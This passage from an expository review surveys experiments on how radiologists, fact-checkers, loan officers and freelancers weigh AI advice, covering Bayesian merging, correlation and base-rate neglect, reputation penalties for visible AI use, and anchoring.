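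How often players changed their minds also depended on the kind of decision. In another version, players drafted their own move and an AI coach commented on it. After hearing from the coach, they changed 30.5% of their offers but only 4% of their decisions about whether to accept someone else's offer. An accept-or-reject model would fit the decisions about accepting offers much better than the decisions about what to offer.

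Numerical advice also allows for compromise. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 people made a forecast, saw recommendations from two AIs and forecast again. In the fitted model, their first forecast had about a third of the weight. Someone who started at 90 and saw two recommendations of 120 would end at about 110, whereas a threshold rule allows only 90 or 120. But an average weight of one third could also come from people who kept their own forecast a third of the time and adopted the advice in full otherwise. We would need to look at individual revisions to tell which happened.

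People sometimes use advice to reach an answer that nobody had suggested. In the quiz tournaments, 7.7% of final answers differed from both AIs' answers. When the players and both AIs were all wrong at first, the teams still got the question right 5.5% of the time, which they could not have done by keeping their own answer or adopting an AI's.

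## Fact-checkers and radiologists: a rational rule fed with wrong beliefs

Someone who combines an AI's opinion with their own into one probability, and acts if it passes a cutoff, is still following a threshold rule. The cutoff may be right for their payoffs while the probability is wrong, for instance because they trust themselves too much or count the same evidence twice. Two experiments, one with radiologists and one with amateur fact-checkers, measured such errors by asking people for probabilities as well as decisions.

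### Merging two opinions

Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence, is easiest to use with odds. We start with the prior odds, which are the odds before anyone has looked at the case, and multiply them by a factor for each piece of evidence. This factor is how many times more likely the evidence is if the answer is yes than if it is no.

The loan officer from the earlier example is 70% sure that refusal is right, and she agrees with an AI that is 80% sure. If the prior odds are 1 to 1 and their evidence is independent, the combined odds are 1 × 4 × 7/3 = 28/3, a probability of about 90%. If the AI has already used everything she knows, the combined probability stays at 80%.

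The prior odds should count only once. If 20% of applications deserve refusal, the prior odds are 1 to 4, and both opinions already take them into account. The AI's evidence must multiply those odds by 16 to reach 4 to 1, and the officer's evidence must multiply them by about 9.3. Multiplying the prior odds by both factors gives merged odds of about 37 to 1, or 97%.

Economists describe biased merging by raising each opinion's factor to a power, called its weight. When the evidence is independent, both weights should be 1. A weight of 0 means ignoring the opinion, and a weight above 1 means reading too much into it.

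### Radiologists with an AI's probabilities

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients. The data are several years older than this version of the paper. One of the project's two trial registrations, *Human Experts and Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal 2023), gives dates of January to May 2022.

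Radiologists read some cases from the X-ray alone, some with the patient's clinical history, some with an AI's probabilities, and some with both. The AI was trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays, and its only input was the X-ray image. For each condition, radiologists gave a probability and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so accuracy meant agreement with the pooled opinion of five specialists.

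The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When radiologists saw its probabilities, their own estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's on average but did not become more accurate. Access to clinical history did improve their accuracy, which suggests that radiologists could add something the AI lacked.

The average was flat because gains in some cases offset losses in others. The AI's figures improved radiologists' assessments when the AI was nearly sure that a condition was absent, but made them worse when it was unsure. The figures also helped radiologists who were unsure, and hurt the assessments of those who were already confident that nothing was wrong. More evidence can't make someone do worse on average if they combine it correctly, so the radiologists were making some kind of mistake.

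To find out which, the researchers studied 68 radiologists who had assessed the same patients with and without the AI. One group waited at least two weeks between assessments to forget the AI's figures. In the best-fitting model, radiologists gave the AI a weight of 0.26 and their own opinion a weight of 0.88, and treated the two as independent.

A loan officer might be 70% sure that an application deserves approval when an AI is 80% sure it doesn't. If their evidence is independent, she should end up 63% sure that it doesn't. With these weights, her confidence in approval would fall only to 60%, and the AI would need to be about 95% sure to change her mind. Her cutoff of one half is still right, but the probability she compares with it is wrong.

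The radiologists' own cutoff was below one half. Agarwal and colleagues estimated from the radiologists' decisions that the typical radiologist considers a false alarm half as bad as a missed condition. Someone with those preferences should recommend follow-up once the probability of the condition passes one third.

### How shared evidence can push a belief the wrong way

The AI's figures did harm because radiologists treated its opinion as independent of their own, when both rested partly on the same X-ray. Giving the AI too little weight can't explain the harm, because a radiologist who moves in the right direction but not far enough still gains something.

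Suppose 10% of patients have a certain condition, and a radiologist sees a shadow on one patient's X-ray. The AI gives this patient a 30% chance of having the condition, but it may usually give patients with such a shadow 50% or more if they really have it. In that case, 30% is mildly reassuring, and she should become less worried. If she compares it with the 10% average instead, she will become more worried. Radiologists in the experiment made this mistake on average when the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, raising their estimates when correctly combining the evidence would have lowered them.

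The researchers identified 22.5% of readings as ones in which neglecting shared evidence would push a radiologist in the wrong direction. In these, seeing the AI's figure widened the average gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the specialists' verdict by about 4 percentage points. Correctly combining the AI's figure with their own judgment would have narrowed it by 8.5 points. In another quarter of readings, where this neglect should do no harm, seeing the AI's figure narrowed the gap by 9.5 points.

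Differences in effort or payoffs don't explain these results well. Offering some radiologists a chance of a $120 bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. Radiologists took about 4% longer with the AI, so they weren't using it to save time. They also lowered their risk estimates when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, whereas fear of being sued might have made them willing only to raise their estimates.

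The researchers leave open whether the radiologists merged the opinions badly because they reasoned badly about probabilities or because they reasoned well from a mistaken picture of the AI. Before starting, the radiologists had seen the AI's accuracy figures and 50 examples of its output, and only 16% of those surveyed afterwards thought it was inaccurate. But a radiologist can know how accurate an AI is without knowing how much its mistakes overlap with her own.

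### How far the weights generalize

The weights depend on a model that may not describe belief changes well. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, 377 people estimated the chance that someone in a photograph was over 21, saw an AI's verdict and revised their estimate. If the verdict "over 21" multiplied everyone's odds by three, someone at 50% would rise by 25 percentage points and someone at 5% by only 9 points. But in the experiment, people changed their estimates most when the AI contradicted a firm opinion. Two other models predicted average revisions better than the one used for the radiologists.

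These participants also stopped revising their opinion once it agreed clearly enough with the AI's. On average, a verdict of "over 21" had no effect when they already thought that at least 62% likely, although fewer than half of the individual participants showed such a cutoff. The pattern may not hold for the radiologists, who saw probabilities rather than only a verdict. But it is a reason not to treat 0.26 as a fixed measure of how much a radiologist trusts AI.

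Other radiologists have followed AI much more readily. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarizes a mammography experiment that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023. They gave 27 radiologists a wrong AI suggestion on 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced radiologists were right 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were right 82.3% and 45.5% of the time, respectively.

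Such drops are hard to reconcile with a weight of 0.26. They reflect individual cases in which readers accepted wrong advice, so they don't show how much a rational reader would have relied on the same advice. Still, we can't conclude that radiologists in general give AI too little weight. Even in the chest X-ray experiment, the weights varied among radiologists, and 48% of them did better with the AI than without it.

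### Fact-checkers who trusted themselves too much

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), people with no special training judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. They had help from GPT-4o and could look things up online. The experiment took place between May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, and April 2025, when the paper first appeared. The figures here come from the paper's January 2026 version.

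In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged whether 30 statements were true. They saw the AI's calibrated probability that each statement was true, and they learned the correct answer after judging it. They earned 35 cents for each right answer and had a chance of winning $20 that grew with the accuracy of their own probability estimates.

People using the AI were right 73.5% of the time, almost exactly as often as the AI alone. They had useful knowledge of their own, since they were right 62% of the time when the AI's confidence was 50%. But when its confidence was above about two-thirds, they would have done better to copy its answer.

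In the second stage, about 2,000 other people tried several ways of dividing the work:

| Who decides | Right answers |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when it is sure, people without its probability otherwise | 74.7% |
| AI when it is sure, people with its probability otherwise | 74.9% |

Fact-checkers got the best results when the computer applied a threshold rule for them, deciding the cases where the AI was confident and leaving them the rest. Showing them the AI's probability on the remaining cases made no significant difference. The findings for radiologists were similar. Researchers estimated that most patients should go to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist who could see the AI's figures.

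### Telling overconfidence from distrust

People who respond too little to an AI may underrate it or overrate themselves. With even prior odds and a cutoff of one half, someone who gives the AI half the weight it deserves makes the same choices as someone who gives their own opinion double the weight it deserves. The second person is surer of every answer, but both people's probabilities always fall on the same side of 50%. Researchers therefore can't distinguish the two mistakes if they record only whether people accept advice.

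Agarwal and colleagues could separate the two because the fact-checkers stated probabilities. In one condition, participants knew only that about 65% of the statements were true, so their answers showed how strong people's own evidence usually was. The researchers assumed that stronger evidence for a statement always leads to a higher stated probability. A person whose evidence is stronger than 80% of other people's should therefore give a higher answer than 80% of them when everyone sees the same AI figure. The researchers used this ranking to match evidence to answers and estimate how far people moved in response to each source. They then compared those movements with how far people would have moved if they had combined the sources correctly.

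The fact-checkers responded much too strongly to their own evidence and nearly the right amount to the AI's. Correcting only their overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, and correcting only their distrust of the AI would have raised it by 0.1. Combining the two sources of evidence perfectly would have raised it by 2.2 points.

Their unadjusted answers also show overconfidence. They were wrong about 29% of the statements they called certainly false and 16% of those they called certainly true. People who hadn't looked anything up were especially badly calibrated.

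The researchers also estimated the same kind of weights for the fact-checkers as for the radiologists. The table applies both sets of weights to the loan officer, who is 70% sure of her own answer, with even prior odds and an AI at 80%.

| | Weight on AI | Weight on own opinion | Sure of own answer if AI agrees | Sure of own answer if AI disagrees | AI confidence needed to change her mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
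| Correct, if independent | 1 | 1 | 90% | 37% | 70% |
| Like the radiologists | 0.26 | 0.88 | 75% | 60% | 95% |
| Like the fact-checkers | 0.8 | 1.6 | 92% | 56% | 84% |

With either set of biased weights, she keeps her own answer when she should change it. But she would still adopt the AI's answer if the AI were confident enough, unlike someone who uses only a fixed cutoff on self-confidence.

The researchers suggest that professionals understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to it. This is plausible, but the two experiments measured people's own opinions differently. For radiologists, the main estimate used the probabilities they had stated without the AI. If those were already too extreme, a weight near 1 would hide the overconfidence. This is less of a worry because the researchers report similar results after recalibrating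 the probabilities. They also cite a 2026 analysis by Martin, in which radiologists with more accurate beliefs about their own accuracy gained more from AI.

If the fact-checkers' problem is overconfidence, publishing the AI's accuracy won't help them much. They need to learn how often they are wrong when they feel certain. That may take a while, since these participants already saw the right answer after every statement.

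The fact-checkers also put in less effort when the AI's probability was close to 0% or 100%, which may have been sensible. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI gave it a 100% chance of being true than when it gave 50%. Overall, showing them the AI's probability cut the average time per statement from 48.3 to 44.6 seconds and the share of statements they looked up from 69% to 63%. The quality of their own evidence hardly changed, except on statements the AI rated as probably false. On those, their chance of being right without the AI's help fell by 2.7 percentage points.

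### When two opinions overlap

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, work out when correlation neglect makes advice harmful. (Saurabh Amin is not the Amin behind the model of lost trust described earlier.) They start from an identity that holds for squared error and several similar measures:

benefit of advice = value of the information added − penalty for misusing it.

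The first term is what someone who merged the opinions perfectly would gain. The second is a penalty for how far the person's actual answers are from that ideal. If the penalty is larger than the gain, the person does better without the AI.

In their model, the person and the AI each see some of the clues in a common pool. Let s be the share of the AI's clues that the person already has, and m the amount of information in the AI's clues. The person knows how reliable the AI is but treats its clues as entirely new. If general background knowledge and the person's own clues are each worth one unit of information, the average squared error is 1/2 without the AI. With it, the error is

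1/(2 + m) + 2sm/(2 + m)².

The first term is what the error would be if no clues overlapped, and the second is the extra error due to overlap.

Suppose the AI's clues are worth 0.8 units and the person already has 80% of them. Merging the two sets of clues perfectly would cut the error from 0.500 to 0.484, a gain of 0.016. But the person counts the shared clues twice, which adds 0.036, so the error rises to 0.520 even though the advice contained new information.

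Which arrangement works best depends on the overlap and on how good the AI is. With the same background knowledge and personal clues as before, the model has three regimes:

| Share of AI's clues the person already has | What works best as the AI improves |
|---|---|
| Below 50% | The person with the AI, then the AI alone |
| 50% to 75% | The person alone, then the person with the AI, then the AI alone |
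| Above 75% | The person alone, then the AI alone |

The boundary is at 50% because a weak AI helps only if more than half of its information is new to the person. Otherwise, the harm from double counting outweighs the benefit of the new clues. The upper boundary is higher when the person knows more relative to general background knowledge.

In the model, the AI alone always ends up more accurate eventually, because people never learn to allow for the overlap between its evidence and their own. If they combined the evidence correctly, keeping them involved would never lower accuracy. Amin and colleagues therefore suggest teaching people about the overlap, or training AI to predict what people miss. The second idea resembles training an AI for cases where its users are unsure, except that the AI would be trained for cases where they lack the evidence, however confident they feel.

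The model may be too pessimistic about people who double count but also give the AI too little weight. When the officer agrees with an AI that already has all of her evidence, double counting takes her to 90% instead of 80%. The radiologists' weights would leave her at 75%, which is closer to 80%. Distrust of the AI can partly cancel double counting, but it didn't cancel enough in the radiology experiment, where the AI's uncertain predictions still did harm.

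### Ignoring how rare something is

The prior odds can go wrong too. At a 2025 workshop, Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues, in *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making*, proposed that over-reliance is often base-rate neglect, which means ignoring how common something is before looking at the case. If an AI flags a condition, the chance that it is present is

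(hit rate × base rate) / (hit rate × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate)).

The hit rate is the share of real cases that the AI flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of healthy cases that it flags. People may go wrong by acting as though the base rate were 50%, or by treating the hit rate as the probability that a flagged case is real.

An example from Amin and colleagues shows how large the error can be. A disease affects 0.1% of patients, and the AI flags 70% of those who have it and 1% of those who don't. A flagged patient has only a 6.5% chance of having the disease. Someone who assumed a base rate of 50% would put the chance at 98.6%, and someone who mistook the hit rate for this chance would say 70%. If a doctor with the same hit and false-alarm rates also suspects the disease, on independent evidence, the chance rises to 83.1%. Two independent flags are therefore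 enough to pass a 50% cutoff, but one is not.

Base-rate neglect also implies that people will trust an all-clear too little. If the AI doesn't flag a patient, the chance of disease is about 0.03%, but someone who assumed a base rate of 50% would put it at 23%. But *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026), a hospital study of AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs, found that radiologists accepted the AI's negative results more readily than its positive ones. Most such scans show no clot, so people who take base rates into account would do roughly the same. The radiologists may also have had other reasons to doubt the positive results.

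The theory fits alarms and simple yes-or-no verdicts better than calibrated probabilities. A calibrated 80% already includes the base rate, so adjusting it again would count the base rate twice. Mikhaylova and colleagues propose an interface that asks for the user's own estimate, then shows the AI's suggestion and calculates the merged probability. A slider shows how the starting estimate affects the result. They don't report a test of the interface. The calculation would need to allow for shared evidence, since the user's estimate may come from the same file as the AI's suggestion.

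### Changing what the screen shows

If people make predictable mistakes when they merge opinions, a designer can change the display to compensate. Dreyfuss and Hoong did this with their yes/no messages for loan specialists. With the message that switched at a score of 50, specialists were right about 6 percentage points more often than without the AI, and decided about 7% faster than with the full score. Messages that switched at 30 or 70 worked less well. The best switching point is roughly the score at which someone who relied only on the AI would change from refusing loans to granting them.

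Simplifying the display doesn't always help. In the fact-checking study, accuracy was 72.5% when people saw one of three probabilities instead of the exact figure, compared with 72.3% with the full display. The loan specialists gained from any change that made them follow the AI more often, because they knew nothing useful that it didn't. The fact-checkers did have useful knowledge of their own, but to apply it they needed to know when the AI was unsure.

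A designer can also exaggerate the AI's confidence. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou tested this in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022). They fitted a model of how people respond to AI advice, then used it to choose what confidence to display. In four tasks involving images, text and tables, people's final answers improved when the AI appeared more confident than it was.

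Exaggerating the AI's confidence can work because it offsets underweighting. An officer with the fact-checkers' weights gives the AI half as much weight as her own opinion, so a bank would have to display 80% confidence as 94% to get the decisions that correct merging would produce. With the radiologists' weights, it would have to display more than 98%. But a colleague who already merged opinions correctly would follow an AI answer displayed at 94% even when she was 90% sure of her own, so she would make worse decisions.

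Dreyfuss and Hoong say their method avoids deception, because "above 50" is true and the specialists know what it means. A figure of 94% for an answer that is right 80% of the time is false as people would ordinarily understand it, even if the bank wants to help the officer decide well. Exaggeration may also stop working, because people could learn over time that the figures are exaggerated, as Agarwal and colleagues warn. If the bank told the officer about the exaggeration, she could convert the 94% back to 80% and would then give it as little weight as before.

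## Freelancers whose use of AI is visible: a cutoff moved by reputation

The radiologists and fact-checkers lost accuracy because they incorrectly combined the AI's opinion with their own. But someone with accurate beliefs may still turn down good advice because of how taking it looks to an employer. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested this in July 2025 by hiring 450 American freelancers through Upwork. Almog paid each of them $10 to sort 50 blurred photographs into 16 categories, a task like the one Tejeda and colleagues used. After choosing a category, the freelancers saw an AI's suggestion. If it differed, they could keep their answer or switch. Almog told them that the AI was right 85% of the time, but that it might miss some images people find easy.

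Workers were competing for a second session at double the pay, which Almog planned to offer to 30% of them. A human resources specialist scored each worker. For a third of the workers, the specialist saw only their final accuracy. For the rest, the specialist also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew what the specialist would see, and that the specialist was instructed to score them on how accurate they were likely to be at the same task with the same AI.

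### How a penalty moves the cutoff

When a worker and the AI disagree about a photograph and only accuracy counts, she should simply compare her self-confidence with the AI's confidence and switch when

p ≤ q.

Now suppose the specialist also marks her down for every switch. Let ρ be this penalty, as a fraction of what a wrong answer costs her. Switching is then worth q − ρ, while keeping her answer is still worth p, so she should switch when

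p ≤ q − ρ.

With q at 0.85 and ρ at 0.10, her cutoff falls from 85% to 75%:

| Her confidence | Value of keeping | Value of switching, hidden | Value of switching, visible | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.75 | Switch either way |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.75 | Switch only if hidden |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.75 | Keep either way |

Between 75% and 85%, she knowingly gives up accuracy. At 80%, keeping her answer lowers her accuracy by 5 percentage points but avoids a penalty equivalent to 10. In Bansal and colleagues' model, accepting the AI's answer also saves effort, but that matters little here because she has already chosen a category.

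The rule uses both figures unadjusted because Almog assumes that the worker doesn't revise her confidence when the AI disagrees. If she did, and if her mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, she would put the AI's chance of being right at 53% and her own at 38%. Keeping her answer would then make her about 16 points less likely to be right, and a penalty of 10 would not stop her from switching. Her cutoff would be about 82% instead of 75%.

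### What the workers did

Workers switched less often when the specialist could see it, and their final answers were worse.

| | Switching hidden | Switching visible |
|---|---|---|
| Switched, share of all photographs | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched, share of disagreements | 64.0% | 56.0% |
| First answers right | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Final answers right | 79.1% | 76.4% |

The share of disagreements is the reliance level defined at the start. Workers with visible switching spent about two seconds longer on each first answer, but the small rise in their first-answer accuracy could easily be due to chance. They also didn't become more selective about which suggestions to take.

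Half of the workers whose switching was visible also read that Almog had assured the specialist of every candidate's strong record on Upwork. The assurance didn't increase switching, though it should have if workers feared that switching would make an unknown freelancer look weak. Compared with workers whose switching was hidden, those who read the assurance switched on 4.6 percentage points fewer photographs, and those who didn't read it switched on 4.0 points fewer. Workers often said that the assurance had raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using less AI.

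To find out what workers feared, Almog let them choose which quality their public feedback would emphasize. Of the workers whose switching was hidden, 11.9% chose confidence in their own judgment over effort or skill, compared with 25.8% of those who expected the feedback to show whether they had used AI more than average. Almog concludes that workers fear AI use will look like a lack of confidence. The instructions may have encouraged this answer, since they warned that heavy AI use might concern future employers. Effort was still the most popular choice in both groups.

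### How large a penalty would explain the shift?

In the second session, 93 of the workers took the specialist's role and scored 20 real profiles, each showing a worker's accuracy and how often that worker had switched. They earned more if the person they were matched with did well, and a high score made a match more likely, so they had a reason to care only about future accuracy. An extra percentage point of accuracy raised a profile's score by 1 point, and an extra percentage point of switching lowered it by 0.36. Three more switches therefore lowered a worker's score by 1.08 points, slightly more than one more wrong answer did.

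This puts ρ at 0.36 and the cutoff at 0.85 − 0.36 = 49%. To check whether the workers behaved as if they expected such a penalty, we have to make an assumption about their confidence, which Almog didn't record. If it was spread evenly between 1 in 16 (a pure guess) and 100%, switching on 64% of disagreements implies a cutoff of about 66%, and switching on 56% implies about 59%. On this assumption, visibility lowered the cutoff by less than 0.08, far less than 0.36. Workers may have expected a milder penalty than they went on to impose, or only some may have expected one at all.

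The lost accuracy suggests a penalty much larger than 0.36. For every 100 photographs, workers with visible switching made 4.3 fewer switches and got 2.7 fewer answers right, a loss of about 0.63 right answers for each switch they gave up. Under the rule, a worker gives up a switch only if it would have gained her less than ρ, so a penalty of 0.36 can explain a loss of at most 0.36 × 4.3, or about 1.5 right answers. Chance could account for the difference, because the estimate of 2.7 has a margin of error of about 1.6 either way.

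But a simulation by Almog also suggests that workers whose switching was visible gave up valuable switches. Almog took the workers whose switching was hidden and undid 14% of their switches at random. Their average gain from the AI fell from 23.8 points to 20.4, almost the same as the 20.3 points that workers with visible switching gained. If the workers with visible switching had given up the switches that mattered least, as the rule predicts, they should have lost less.

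One possible reason is that people judge their own answers poorly when photographs are this blurred. A worker who feels 80% sure may be right much less often, so she gives up far more accuracy than she thinks. In that case, she moved her cutoff because of her reputation, but lost so much accuracy by moving it because she was overconfident.

### Too little switching even in private

If accuracy was their only goal, workers already relied on the AI too little when nobody could see them switch. The AI alone would have been right 85% of the time, 5.9 percentage points more often than these workers were with its help. The whole gap comes from the roughly 17% of photographs on which they overruled the AI, where it was right about 34 points more often than they were.

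A worker who knew exactly when the AI was right would also have switched more often. Workers whose switching was hidden agreed with the AI on about 52 of every 100 photographs. The AI got 85 right, so at least 33 of its right answers were on the 48 photographs where they disagreed. Switching only on those would mean switching on at least 68% of disagreements, compared with the actual 64%.

Workers whose switching was visible finished 8.6 points below the AI. Visibility accounts for only 2.7 of those points, and the rest needs another explanation, such as overconfidence. Still, about 25% of workers whose switching was hidden did better than the AI by choosing well between its answers and their own, as did 18.5% of those whose switching was visible.

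### Image concerns without money

The Upwork workers had a financial reason to care about their image. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025) reports a companion study that removed this reason. In it, 220 people did the same task and earned a $5 bonus if their final answer to one randomly chosen photograph was right. They all learned the result in a short video call with Almog. Half of them knew in advance that the call would also compare their AI use with the average, though the comparison did not affect their earnings.

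Participants who expected a review of their AI use switched on 39.5% of photographs, compared with 44.0% in the other group, and their final accuracy was 78.2% instead of 80.9%. On average, they gave up about 14 cents of expected bonus. Before the call, 42 of these 110 participants said they felt uncomfortable about it, compared with 27 of 110 in the other group. The real effect of embarrassment may be larger, since people who dislike video calls could decline to take part.

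In an exploratory analysis, the effect came almost entirely from participants who were not white. Almog suggests that image concerns could worsen inequality at work. But the Upwork experiment, with about twice as many people, showed no such difference by race, so the result in the smaller study may well be due to chance.

The rule p ≤ q − ρ works the same way whether ρ stands for lost work or an awkward conversation. This makes the rule flexible, but it also means a researcher who knows exactly what people are paid may still not know their payoffs.

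### When overruling the AI looks worse

Reputation can also push people towards an AI's advice. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a person who loses more from a mistake if it goes against a recommendation. Suppose an AI recommends refusing a loan. After considering everything, including that recommendation, the loan officer thinks there is a 40% chance of default. She loses 1 point if she grants a loan that defaults or refuses one that the applicant would have repaid. Her expected loss is 0.4 if she grants the loan and 0.6 if she refuses it, so she should grant it.

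Now suppose a default costs her an extra point if the AI had advised against the loan. The expected cost of granting rises to 0.8, so she refuses, although she still thinks that the applicant will probably repay. More generally, let b be her belief that the AI is right and Δ the extra cost of wrongly overruling it. She follows the AI when

b(1 + Δ) ≥ 1 − b,

which simplifies to b ≥ 1/(2 + Δ). Her cutoff is 1/2 without the extra cost and 1/3 if Δ is 1.

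The officer in Lagziel and Tsodikovich's model, who minds being wrong alone more than being wrong with the AI, has preferences of this kind. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that such preferences often come from institutions. For example, a doctor who departs from accepted practice and harms a patient may face a lawsuit. But McLaughlin and Spiess also show that loss aversion, feeling losses more strongly than equal gains, has the same effect without any outside threat. If the officer sees following the AI as the default, wrongly overruling it feels like a loss and rightly overruling it feels like a gain. If losses feel twice as large as gains, she will overrule the AI only when she is more than twice as likely to be right as it is, which again gives a cutoff of 1/3.

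The pressure to follow the AI is often stronger when it advises refusing a loan. The officer's manager can see her mistake if she grants a loan against the AI's advice and the applicant defaults, but not if she wrongly refuses one that the AI advised granting. We should therefore expect her to follow advice to refuse too readily, but not necessarily advice to grant.

McLaughlin and Spiess propose that the AI should recommend the safe option less often, or give no recommendation in borderline cases. Giving no recommendation withholds some information, but it lets the officer act on what she knows without fear of contradicting the AI. In their model, advice can do more harm than good if the officer's own information is much better than the AI's and she has enough to lose by overruling it. They don't test the proposal on people.

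Some employers reward AI use directly, which makes ρ negative. In *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied a medical-device company that required about 5,000 employees to send at least 200 queries a month to an AI assistant. Many employees stopped right at the target, and 31% of queries were repeats or unrelated to work. When the company revised its incentives and lowered the target to 100, queries fell by 30%, and repeated or off-task queries made up about 90% of the drop. Monthly sales per sales employee rose by 7%. The study doesn't measure a cutoff, because sending a query isn't the same as adopting an answer, but it shows that visible use can be a poor measure of what people think of an AI's advice.

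### Telling reputation from bias

A researcher who assumed that the Upwork workers cared only about accuracy would see them rejecting better answers than their own, and might diagnose algorithm aversion. Their choices alone couldn't rule this out. Suppose an AI is right 85% of the time, and a worker keeps her own answer whenever it has more than a 75% chance of being right. At least three explanations fit equally well:

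| Explanation | Why her cutoff is 75% | What would raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | She knows both figures, but each switch costs her 0.10 | Hiding her switches |
| Distrust of the AI | She thinks the AI is right only 75% of the time | Evidence of the AI's accuracy |
| Overconfidence | She feels 85% sure when her real chance is 75% | Feedback on her own answers |

The same problem arises with people who follow an AI too often. An officer who refuses a loan because she could lose her job for overruling the AI may seem to have stopped thinking about the application.

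Almog could isolate the effect of reputation because workers in both groups had the same information about the AI, and the groups differed only in what the specialist would see. The gap in switching is therefore good evidence that being observed matters. Real workplaces seldom allow such a clean comparison. Almog cites a 2024 study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, which found that judges used an algorithm's recommendations differently when they faced more public scrutiny. But the scrutiny increased around elections, when the judges' incentives changed too.

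### Is it rational to protect one's image?

Economists usually take people's goals as given and ask whether they pursue them well. By this standard, a freelancer who wants more work and correctly expects evaluators to mark her down for switching is right to switch less. Of the 93 workers who scored profiles, 69 penalized switching to a statistically significant degree and only one rewarded it. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments, with 4,439 people in total, in which people who used AI at work expected and received lower ratings for competence and motivation.

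The evaluators, too, may have had a good reason for penalizing switching. If two workers finish with the same accuracy and one switched less, that worker probably gave better first answers. Fifty photographs give only a rough measure of accuracy, so knowing how often a worker switched could help predict who will do well next time. That doesn't mean 0.36 is the right penalty, since a worker who rarely switches may also be ignoring good advice.

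On the opposite view, a decision is rational only if it serves the purpose of the task. A patient gains nothing from a test that a doctor orders only to avoid blame. McLaughlin and Spiess describe recommendation-dependent preferences as a departure from standard rational models, and they judge decisions by the outcome alone. They also consider an employer who counts the extra cost of overruling the AI as a real loss. The officer's choices then match the employer's goals, but the cost remains.

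It seems reasonable to treat a lawsuit or a lost contract as a real payoff, because it would still matter to someone who had thought the decision through. Loss aversion is harder to defend, because it can lead the officer to refuse a loan when the screen shows a recommendation and grant it when the screen doesn't, even if she thinks default is equally likely in both cases. Embarrassment falls between the two. Giving up 14 cents to avoid it is hardly irrational, but people in the companion study who expected a review were less likely to agree strongly that they had made good use of the AI (38 of 110, compared with 55 of 110). They may have accepted the trade knowingly, as Almog suggests, or regretted it.

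Even if each worker's choice is rational, the group can end up worse off. Almog fixed the number of second-session offers in advance, so a worker could improve her chances of getting one only by lowering another worker's. The employer lost accuracy, and the workers as a group gained no extra work.

As with effort costs, a researcher who can choose ρ freely could make almost any level of reliance look rational. The explanation can be tested only if someone measures the penalty separately from the behaviour it is meant to explain, as Almog did by asking workers to score each other. That measurement supports the direction of the shift, but a penalty of 0.36 accounts for little more than half of the accuracy workers lost.

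## Anchoring or saved effort: two explanations of over-reliance

The freelancers turned down good advice because someone was watching, but researchers more often worry about people who accept an AI's wrong answer when they could have found the right one themselves. The two main explanations are saved effort and anchoring. In the first, people skip checking the answer when it doesn't seem worth the effort. In the second, they see the AI's answer before forming their own, and it pulls their judgment towards it.

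The explanations suggest different remedies. If loan officers are saving effort, their bank should make files quicker to check or penalize mistakes more heavily. If they are anchoring on the AI's answer, the bank should hide it until they have formed their own.

Most of the experiments below measure over-reliance by counting wrong acceptances, meaning the AI's wrong suggestions that people accept.

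### What each explanation predicts

Suppose the loan officer can find out for certain whether the AI is right by checking the file, at an effort cost of λ. With the same payoffs as before, accepting the AI's answer is worth (1 + β)q − β on average, and checking is worth 1 − λ. She should check when

λ < (1 + β)(1 − q).

The right-hand side is the chance that the AI is wrong, multiplied by the points she saves by catching the mistake. If the AI is 80% sure and β is 1, checking is worthwhile as long as the effort is worth less than 0.4 points to her. Wrong acceptances should therefore fall when checking takes less effort or errors carry a larger penalty.

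This formula does not depend on whether an officer sees the file or the recommendation first, so two officers who have read the same file with the same care and seen the same recommendation should make the same decision.

Anchoring predicts that it matters whether people see the AI's advice before or after the evidence. People start from the first answer they see and adjust away from it, but stop too soon. An officer who sees the AI's advice to refuse before opening the file should end up closer to refusing than one who reads the file first. More time should reduce this effect, because it lets people keep adjusting.

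Both explanations can predict that more time helps, so order is a better test between them. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) draws on a theory by Lieder and colleagues in which people stop adjusting early because further thought isn't worth the time. On that view, anchoring is itself a way of saving effort.

### Giving people more time

Rastogi and colleagues ran two experiments on decision time. In the first, 47 people predicted whether students would pass or fail a class from ten facts about each student, such as absences and past failures. They practised on 15 cases, and the researchers told them that the AI was right 85% of the time. They then judged 36 more students, with the AI's prediction on screen from the start and 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each.

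The researchers reversed eight of the AI's correct predictions, choosing cases where people should have been able to spot the mistake. People disagreed with these planted errors 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. On the other cases, they disagreed about 10% of the time with either time limit.

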